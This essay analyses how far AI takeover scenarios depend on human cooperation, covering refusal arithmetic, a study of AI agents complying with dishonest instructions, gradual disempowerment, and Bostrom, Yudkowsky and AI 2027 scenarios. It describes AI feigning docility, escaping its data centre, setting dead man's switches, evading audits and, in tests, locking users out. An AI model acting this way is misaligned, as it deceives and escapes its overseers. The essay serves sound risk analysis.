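If 60 per cent of the people refuse, an all-human force keeps 40 per cent of its strength, a half-automated force keeps 70 per cent, and a force that is nine-tenths automated keeps 94 per cent. But refusal has a larger effect when it comes from people in essential jobs. If the humans in the nine-tenths automated force load the ammunition and repair the drones, their refusal could still stop the force after a few days.

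### Would a machine refuse?

The formula assumes that machines always obey. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to that in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

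About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were when they gave a machine exact rules for reporting. When they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. Setting a goal let them leave the machine to infer what they wanted, without telling it to lie.

Other studies in the series gave written instructions to human agents and to AI models, including GPT-4, and compared their behaviour. When the instructions called for outright cheating on the die rolls, the AI agents complied 93 per cent of the time and the people 42 per cent. In a second task, in which agents reported taxable income, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. Warnings added to the instructions reduced the AI agents' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating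 worked best, but anyone planning a coup would leave such a ban out of the instructions.

Online workers with no commanding officer told these lies, which were small and involved small sums. People under pressure from an authority can be far more obedient. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum because a researcher told them to continue. The 42 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many soldiers would obey an illegal order. The gap between people's and machines' obedience is more informative, though nobody has measured it in tasks involving weapons.

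An AI's refusal also differs from a person's because someone whose order is rejected can rephrase it and try again on a fresh copy with no memory of the first attempt. If each attempt were independent and had a 7 per cent chance of refusal, two attempts would both be refused only about one time in 200. By the same calculation, two people who each had a 58 per cent chance of refusing would both refuse about a third of the time, and either could warn a colleague or call a journalist. Copies of one model also tend to respond alike, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent checks on an order.

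Companies have since replaced the models in the *Nature* study, and newer ones can behave differently. In 2025, in artificial tests that encouraged Claude Opus 4 to act boldly, Anthropic's model sometimes reacted to serious wrongdoing by locking users out of computer systems or emailing the police and the press. In January 2026 the company published a set of principles for Claude that draws on much the same history as Sharp. In it, Anthropic asks the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them.

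A model that refused to join a coup would restore some of the lost check, but only if its developer trained it to refuse and the customer accepted that. Anthropic's principles don't cover some specialised models. The Pentagon's strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. Because a coup is unlawful, a model could meet that requirement and still refuse to join one, if it recognised the coup. But the appeals court accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions might make it unreliable for military operations, and other suppliers have probably noticed the ruling.

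An AI that overrules people whenever it thinks they are wrong would itself be a loss-of-control problem. A safer AI would refuse to take part and leave people to decide what to do next. It would not lock its commanders out or resist being switched off.

None of this helps much when the AI itself is plotting. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has no reason to refuse its own plan, and its monitors are mostly AIs that are either too weak to understand it or already on its side. If commanders in 2028 remove people from decisions, the only AIs left that might object are those that failed to stop Agent-4.

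## Scenarios in which people give up control willingly

The commanders in *AI 2027* let weapons act without human approval because an AI with hidden aims has warned them of a threat. In some other scenarios, people hand over control without such deception, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. These scenarios are explicitly about human cooperation.

### Institutions that no longer need people

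Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence governments, markets and culture deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because these institutions can't run without human work. This second kind of influence may matter more, but people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms grow coffee and ship it across the world because millions of people want it and have the wages to buy it. If AI did most of the work, income would go mainly to the owners of AI, and firms would have less reason to produce what everyone else wants.

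States rely on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies, while governments that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have an effect similar to that of oil revenue. Culture also depends on people, since an idea spreads only if someone believes it and passes it on. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

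Each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to the person who makes it. A company that delegates decisions to AI can act faster than one that doesn't, and a ministry that does so may provide better services with less petty corruption. Students and employers then stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so fewer people are able to take the work back if the change turns out badly.

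Using one institution to fix a problem in another may only move the problem from one to the other. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later restricts their rights, they can't pressure it by withholding work or money.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have little say in what happens, while in the worse one AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners' incentives drive the process.

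The argument may overstate how much people's influence depends on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, though it had been one for decades before it found any. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers, and Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and government offices, so neither case is a good guide to a country that needs almost no human labour.

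### Systems too useful to switch off

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control of AI they had chosen to use. In the first, people give AI goals that are easy to measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes, for example, can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it, and an AI that learns by trial and error will do whatever lowers the number. People correct such problems until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, because people are also getting richer. Countries that slow their use of AI fall behind economically and militarily.

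In the second scenario, training happens to produce some AI systems that seek influence. Their best strategy at first is to be useful and look harmless, so they behave like systems with good intentions. That changes once society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and it is ignored.

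Christiano worried that people who promptly fixed every small failure might never get a medium-sized warning, the kind that would justify expensive precautions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such a warning, and OpenAI paused some of its research. But the attack doesn't seem to have reduced reliance on AI, since demand in September was high enough for OpenAI to turn away some new subscribers.

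*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI (the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work), argues that any AI capable of threatening humanity would probably already be running much of the economy, because businesses want to connect the most capable system to everything they do. In this scenario, people would "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". The essay gives only its author's view.

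Taking back control would be much harder. The essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 100 patients a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die each week, even though everyone had recently accepted saving only 100. A less dramatic real case followed Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

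The hospital would lose less if it had kept staff who could work without the AI, the way many hospitals keep paper procedures for computer failures. Those staff would need regular practice, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

MIRI's essay also points out that advanced AI has nothing like an off switch. OpenAI has since built one for its research jobs, but its September pause left ChatGPT running. That was reasonable, since the models that had broken the rules were not the public ones. But it means the pause did not test whether a company could switch off something its customers depend on.

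### A firm that keeps human sign-off

Friction can give people time to discover a scheming AI's plan, but when people give up control willingly, there may be no plan to discover. Friction still slows each handover, though businesses make money by removing it.

MIRI's essay compares two investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The second firm's approach works only if the AI reliably beats human traders, and a firm that drops its checks too early may not survive. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software, and it soon had to sell itself to a rival.

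A simple calculation shows when dropping them starts to pay. Suppose two health insurers use the same AI to decide which treatments to cover, and one has a person review every decision. A review costs r and catches a share c of serious mistakes. If a share e of decisions are serious mistakes, and each costs the insurer L, reviews pay for themselves when:

c × e × L > r

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of serious mistakes, which cost the insurer $10,000 each. If the AI makes one such mistake in 1,000 decisions, the average review prevents $8 in losses, so the insurer that keeps reviews does better. If the AI improves to one mistake in 10,000, the average review prevents only 80 cents in losses. The rival without reviews then saves $4.20 per decision, or $4.2 million a year if it makes a million decisions.

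The insurer's calculation leaves out harm to patients. If each mistake also does $90,000 of harm to a patient, which the insurer never pays for, the review is still worth $8 to the insurer and the patient together. A law that made insurers pay for all the harm would give them a reason to keep the review. But after another tenfold improvement in the AI, the review wouldn't be worth its cost even under that law.

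The formula also treats mistakes as unrelated, so it can't account for Christiano's second danger, in which many systems behave well for years and then fail together. A firm stops checking its systems because they have a long record of good decisions, but that record doesn't rule out such a failure.

The careful firms lose market share faster when dropping reviews gives their competitors a larger advantage. Suppose a tenth of the industry drops its reviews and grows by 15 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 10 per cent. The firms without reviews would need nearly 50 years to reach half the market. If they doubled in size every year while the others did not grow, they would need a little over three years. But the careful firms might drop their own reviews long before then.

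### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to adopt AI gradually. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Similarly, although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

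"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The paper argues that an AI would have to prove itself on less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that careless companies usually win. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, leads its industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. The law in the insurance example would work the same way.

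They largely agree with MIRI's essay about human sign-off. They expect a person who must approve every action to start approving without scrutiny or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer less burdensome controls, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

The insurer could, for instance, audit one decision in 20, at a cost of 25 cents per decision. Each year its auditors would review 50,000 decisions, including about five serious mistakes, and catch four of them. That would prevent very little harm directly. But if the AI began making serious mistakes ten times as often, the auditors would catch about 40, and the insurer could stop using it. Audits therefore work well against an AI that gets worse by accident, but less well against one that can tell which decisions the auditors will see.

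Narayanan and Kapoor themselves identify social media as an industry where this kind of control has failed. Companies have competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the feeds cause. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble social media more than aviation, since there would be no crash to investigate. The essay leaves out military AI, where the Pentagon is deliberately removing delays, as the previous section described.

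They have since refined their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, separates the claim that adoption will be slow from the claim that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, so a reader can accept one without the other. They think such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argued for spreading defences across society, because restricting who can build AI relies on a single chokepoint. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim about slow adoption and the claim about control.

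Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintained that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The most likely candidate for such a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, though Narayanan isn't very worried about it. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work of deciding what to do next because they won't trust AI with unknown unknowns. This view is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than it first appears, because if AI does everything that people can specify, people have already lost most of the influence they had from being needed and must rely on deliberate influence.

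### What people handed over in 2026

The evidence on how much authority AI agents now have is patchy, and most of it concerns software. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such fast adoption doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because engineers can test code and undo changes. Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. In Google DeepMind's October figures, people still steered or contributed to most code changes, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's June essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

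Other users have been less careful, and have evidently trusted agents with things they cared about before the agents were reliable. In an April article in *Time* quoted by Currier (2026), John Palfrey wrote that people were giving agents access to their email and bank accounts, and that the consequences included deleted inboxes and outages at Amazon's cloud business. In February, Kapoor, Narayanan and a colleague had already proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because it was lagging behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

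These cases are consistent with people delegating quickly when it is easy and nobody stops them. They are a poor test of whether hospitals, courts and banks will do the same, which is what the two sides disagree about most. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Regular figures on these would be more informative than another count of lines of code.

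### The November dispute

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars and argue that once AI is demonstrably safer than people, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical.

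Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in February for turning decisions over to AI where lives or safety are at stake. But Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rivals took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that the idea of a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks it would be good.

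Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) described Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

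All these executives have products to sell, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Still, none of them publicly favours letting AI govern, which makes a deliberate, announced handover look less likely. Their stance is much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone favouring it.

Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works well for cars, because passengers choose where to go and regulators can withdraw a company's licence, as they did with Cruise. It is harder to apply inside a government, because most governing consists of tasks. Officials could let AI draft bills, decide benefit claims and choose whom to audit without deciding that AI should govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar result, in which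 people no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

Amodei is more cautious about AI that builds the next generation of AI. He thinks people should keep meaningful supervision over it, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than they can control. Narayanan accepts that this development could overturn the normal-technology view. Claude's share of Anthropic's code shows how much of this work AI already does, but not how closely anyone checks it.

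## Scenarios that claim to need almost no human help

Gradual disempowerment scenarios assume that nearly everyone cooperates, but in others a superintelligence needs so little human help that refusing it would hardly slow the system down. The best-known examples are by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, though both scenarios still rely on a few people.

### Bostrom's covert strike

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. First, programmers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but initially needs them to do most of the work. Second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be docile while it gathers money and computing power. Fourth, when it no longer needs secrecy, it strikes, perhaps with a self-replicating weapon already spread around the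 world in amounts too small to notice.

Bostrom gives this AI "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom also assumes that the AI wouldn't choose a plan so stupid that people today could see why it would fail.

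People still matter in the first three phases. Scientists build the AI and keep it running, and the AI may have to talk its guards into connecting it to the internet. It may also recruit people to do physical work, although Bostrom thinks "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough. The scenario also assumes that the AI has no equals yet and that nobody has prepared effective safety measures.

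The secret phase also depends on governments not intervening. Bostrom expected them to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff, so either intelligence agencies would have to miss this one or political leaders would have to ignore their warnings. He considered that possible, partly because the agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard. Governments now know about the leading AI companies, but they don't necessarily know what a particular model is planning.

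Bostrom explains why such a plot would be harder for a human group. If 60 members of a group of 100 seized power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could turn on the remaining 25, and so on. Each member therefore has a reason to oppose the first seizure. A single AI avoids this problem, but a population of AIs with different goals might not.

### One order and one errand

Bostrom's book includes an early version of Yudkowsky's story about molecular machines, which Yudkowsky retold in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In the story, an AI designs molecules that assemble themselves into a crude microscopic factory, which builds better machines. In the 2022 version, the final product is "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines, made of something as strong as diamond, that copy themselves using sunlight and air. The table lists the human steps, including those the story leaves out.

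| What has to happen | Who has to cooperate | Stated or silent |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets onto the internet | Its developer, by allowing or failing to prevent it | Access stated, the developer's part silent |
| A firm makes and ships the molecules | The firm's staff | Stated |
| Someone mixes them | A person who doesn't know the client is an AI | Stated |
| The AI keeps running in the meantime | Data-centre staff and power companies | Silent |
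| Nobody investigates in time | The developer, the firm, the police | Silent |

It is easy to believe that someone would run the errand, since fraudsters persuade strangers to do odd things every day. Getting the order past the firm may be harder if its country requires firms to screen biological orders.

The AI's power supply is a bigger gap. *AGI Ruin* says a sufficiently capable AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure, but the machines in its example only spread and kill. They would also have to supply the AI with electricity. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they expect such machines to be able to join together and build larger structures, including power plants.

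*AGI Ruin* lists other ways an AI could become dangerous. Its developer might authorise it to build molecular machines, or it might hack enough computers to create something smarter than itself. It might also manipulate anyone who communicates with it. All of these involve people who give permission, fail to protect their computers or believe what the AI tells them. But they involve very few people, so a general refusal to cooperate would achieve little unless it included those people.

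### What a lower bound can show

Yudkowsky calls the story a "lower-bound model", meaning that he expects a far more capable mind to find a method at least as good. He chose molecular machines because researchers had already analysed what physics would allow. Bostrom also treats the details of his scenario as illustrations, because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human could.

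Biology offers some support for the claim about physics. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. They also argue that evolution is limited because it can only make small changes to what already exists. For example, a nerve between a giraffe's brain and throat runs down the neck and back up, a detour no engineer would choose. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, is more cautious, and says in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that it is "highly uncertain" whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's resources.

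The story works as a lower bound only if its example can be achieved soon enough to matter. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a successful prediction about miniaturisation. By their own figures, though, the storage element in a modern memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds 1/57 as much. Feynman was right about what physics allowed, but the whole electronics industry still hasn't achieved it after decades of work.

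Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably invent something at least as powerful as these machines, but they don't consider this guess essential to their argument. They deliberately left the technology out of Sable's takeover, which is partly why Sable needs so many more helpers.

### Ten months with a diamond surface

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines early research towards such machines. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build them out of diamond and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its members used computer simulations to design a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the better of two designs left the atoms in place only once in five attempts. A later paper reported that it worked every time, which titotal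 found hard to believe.

Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried to do this in a laboratory. After ten months it had produced a few poor images of the diamond surface. Without better images, the researchers couldn't have checked whether any atoms had landed in the right place. Whenever the tip of their instrument lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which went much better. The wider project seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

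This was a small project with little money, and diamond is only one possible material, so the project's failure is weak evidence that nobody could ever build such machines, but better evidence that calculations can miss practical problems. An expert could foresee some of the trouble. Moriarty had warned in 2004 that even the simplest step would be nearly impossible in practice, but he knew this from years of experiments in which molecules stuck to the tip when they should have moved. An AI could learn a lot from published accounts of such failures, but only if someone had already failed in the relevant way.

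In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. titotal deliberately left out an intelligence explosion, so the estimate is little help in judging how fast a superintelligence could work.

### Every test needs another errand

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that physical tests would slow down a superintelligence, but expect it to need fewer experiments than people. It could get more out of existing data, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct.

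One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better equipment and methods. This shows how much faster research can become when people work on whatever is holding it up. But the project still took thirteen years, and people had to develop the better equipment first.

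The delay depends mainly on how many rounds of testing must happen one after another. Suppose a round takes ten days, including ordering, delivery, mixing and analysis. Thirty rounds would take 300 days however fast the AI thought. Running a hundred tests at once would make each round more informative but no shorter. If better reasoning reduced the thirty rounds to three, the work would take a month. Nobody knows how many rounds a molecular factory would need.

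The number of rounds also affects how much human help the AI needs. Yudkowsky's story has a single errand because the molecules apparently work the first time. With thirty rounds, someone has to fill thirty orders and run thirty errands. If each round had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the plan would have a 98 per cent chance of staying secret through one round and about a 55 per cent chance through thirty. Using the same helper throughout would mean less recruiting, but that person might become suspicious after repeated errands.

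An AI could avoid these errands by automating the laboratory. But titotal argues that staff in an ordinary laboratory work at human speed, while an automated one needs people to build it and would probably take more than a few years. A commenter replied that a million superintelligences might build such a laboratory in a year or two, and gave roughly even odds of some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory. But the commenter assumed that the AIs would have "an obedient human nation of servants", and agreed that working in secret would be harder. When titotal asked whether anyone in that nation would warn the rest of the world, the commenter put the question aside.

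The reader's scenario may well be possible, but it doesn't support one in which the AI needs only one unwitting helper. An AI with a whole country working for it would already have gone a long way towards taking over.

### Three attacks and one power supply

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable takes one of many routes to the same result, so their case doesn't rest on any single story. They argue, "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." They would have liked to tell ten or a hundred stories but lacked the time and space. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible route.

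A commenter on the forum post *For FAI* similarly argues that an AI would have a dozen technologies it could use and would probably succeed with at least one. If each independently had a 20 per cent chance of working, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one worked.

But the chances aren't independent if every route needs the same thing. Suppose an AI is trying to kill everyone and survive, and could use a pandemic, automated weapons or a war between states. Each attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. After any of them, the AI would still need electricity and repairs. If its machines have only a 20 per cent chance of providing these without people, its overall chance of success falls to 17.5 per cent.

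With k possible attacks, each with probability p, and a common need that the AI can meet with probability c, the chance of success is:

c × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Even a hundred attacks couldn't raise the total chance of success above 20 per cent. Raising the chance of meeting the need they all share from 20 to 40 per cent would double the total. An AI with several promising attacks would therefore gain much more from working on its power supply than from inventing another attack.

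The attacks' outcomes could also be linked because they all depend on the AI's ability. If a capable enough AI would succeed at all three and a weaker one would fail at all three, having three options would be no better than having one. The chance that at least one works would stay at 50 per cent, and that figure does not account for the power supply.

In *AI 2027* and the Sable story, people at first do the physical work the AI needs. Only molecular machines would let an AI do without both people and a large robot workforce. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this possibility a very low probability, while Lee thinks it plausible that the technology would take decades to develop. Even in Cotra's version, superintelligent AIs in a data centre begin by directing people and robots in laboratory research.

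The many-paths argument is therefore much stronger for takeover than for extinction, because an AI that takes over can still rely on people to run the power stations. Far fewer routes work without people, and those routes depend on technology that nobody has built.

Even scenarios that stop short of extinction share some requirements. For example, an AI that plans to work outside its developer's control must first escape. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the obstacles that Sable overcomes as opportunities to stop an AI like it. Better security at biology laboratories would make one kind of attack harder, whereas better security at AI companies would hinder every plan that requires stealing the model. Security at AI companies would do less against an AI that the company trusts and keeps running.

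### Whether the claim can be tested

If defenders can always replace a refuted story with another, it is hard to see what evidence would change anyone's mind. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three run Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

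Their essay is mostly about what AIs would want, not how one could take over. But their complaint also applies to Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence wouldn't choose a plan that we could predict would fail. If someone finds a flaw in a particular plan, Bostrom can answer that the AI would have noticed the flaw and chosen another plan.

That answer has some merit, because a beginner can confidently expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But this confidence comes from many earlier games in which both players started with the same pieces, and a champion who started with only a king and two pawns might well lose. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, and it would start without hands, factories or a power supply of its own.

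Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably point out that the failed aircraft designs of the seventeenth century didn't show that flight was impossible, but those failures were good evidence that nobody would fly in that century. Similarly, failed attempts to build molecular machines are better evidence about how soon an AI could have them than about whether they could ever exist. The timing matters because an AI will need people for as long as it has to wait for its machines.

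Barnett and colleagues also doubt there will be a sharp divide between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs that nobody can stop. They compare AIs in between to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. If they are right, people can test the many-paths claim on weaker systems. Researchers could, for instance, measure how many rounds of laboratory work successive models need to design a harmless protein that does a particular job. If the number fell quickly towards one, scenarios that need almost no human help would become more believable. If it stayed high while the models improved at everything else, the need for experiments would look like a more lasting limit.

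### What the 2026 mathematics results change

Some of the abilities in these stories are no longer hypothetical. Kraus noted in December 2025 that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was then unsolved. In November 2026, AI was used to prove it, so people can no longer dismiss such stories on the grounds that machines can't outdo the best mathematicians.

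However, Kraus doubted that a world with such capable AI would be as unsuspecting as the book's, where intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. The response to the July 2026 attack partly supports this doubt, since Hugging Face publicly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system within days, before OpenAI had admitted any involvement.

The proof is weaker evidence about molecular machines. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without materials or experiments. A molecular machine has to work among impurities and stray molecules that its designer may not know about. As titotal explains, the equations for how atoms behave are too hard to solve exactly for most systems, so scientists use approximations. Better mathematics could improve these and reduce the number of experiments, but someone would still have to find out where the approximations are wrong.

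AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how far computation can replace laboratory work. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict those shapes, and *AGI Ruin* notes that they ask less often now. In minutes or hours, AlphaFold 2 can predict a structure that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over about five decades. No similar data exist for artificial molecular factories, because nobody has built such a factory.

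## What each scenario becomes when people refuse or delay

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the AI can do next. Agent-5 would lose months if the factories in *AI 2027*'s economic zones couldn't get parts, but if a stranger refused to mix the chemicals in Yudkowsky's 2022 story, the AI would probably ask somebody else.

### Thirty refusals

Each column of the table covers one kind of human step and supposes that the people a story relies on for that step refuse early enough to matter, while everyone else behaves as in the plot. In the "overlooking" column, refusing means acting on a warning. "Ends" means that the takeover in that story fails, though another company could still start a new one. A dagger marks a verdict stated in the scenario or built into its plot. The other verdicts are inferences.

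| Scenario | Authorising | Supplying | Labouring | Overlooking | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Ends† | Delays | Delays | Ends† | Another route |
| Sable | Ends | Another route† | Another route† | Ends† | Delays |
| Clymer's U3 | Delays | Delays | Delays | Ends | No change |
| Cotra's rogue deployment | Delays | Another route | Delays | Ends | Delays |
| Gradual disempowerment | Ends | Delays | No change | No change | Ends |
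| Molecular machines | Another route† | Another route† | Another route† | No change | No change |

Four of the six scenarios end if people act on a warning, and those people mostly work at the AI company or oversee it. Refusing to supply or work ends none of the scenarios, so suppliers and workers elsewhere can usually only delay them.

Both daggers for *AI 2027*'s "ends" verdicts come from its slowdown ending, where the committee restrains Agent-4 and outside researchers catch it lying. Because both happen together, we can't tell from this ending whether either would have been enough alone.

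MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that gives only its author's view, argues that even refusal and delay together would come too late. *AI 2027* asks why Agent-4 would escape from its data centre. The essay answers that Agent-4 could read the published scenario's slowdown ending, see that a committee might shut it down, and get out first. It might also set up dead man's switches that would go off if anyone stopped it. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might then host it in return for economic and political help.

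If that is right, the cell should read "another route". But this route requires more human cooperation, since a foreign government would have to take the AI in, find it enough computers and protect it from US retaliation. A failed escape would also give the committee the proof it lacks in the story. "Ends" therefore seems fair for a refusal in September 2027, but less fair with each month that Agent-4 keeps running the company's security.

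It is also debatable whether the takeover in *AI 2027* depends on officials deferring to Agent-5. If they stopped relying on it, Agent-5 could try the coup it considers in late 2027, but that might well fail because people could probably still shut it down at that point.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the Sable story ends if the company acts on the warning signs, but the company must do so before the sixteen-hour run.

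All five "another route" verdicts with daggers depend on the same general claim that a capable enough AI would find some other way. The book at least shows Sable using several sources of processors and laboratory help at once, while the 2022 story mostly assumes the AI would think of alternatives. A new route might also take much longer, in which case the refusal would delay the AI.

In Clymer's story, the company carries on because of its competitors. If its leaders refused to continue, a rival would probably take its place some months later. Trust in the judgement of the AI, U3, matters less, because U3 secretly takes over its makers' infrastructure.

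Outcomes such as "ends" have to be read differently for gradual disempowerment because no AI is plotting. A single firm that keeps people in charge falls behind its competitors, so the scenario ends only if nearly all firms and governments refuse together. Chip shortages would slow the process but leave the incentives to replace people in place. Strikes might even speed it up by giving employers another reason to automate. Noticing the trend would not change it by itself, but people would need good data on it to organise a refusal that large.

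### "More than 50% of the way"

In August 2026, Cotra wrote that the attack on Hugging Face felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", on a path that starts with a takeover of the AI company. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her argument at length.

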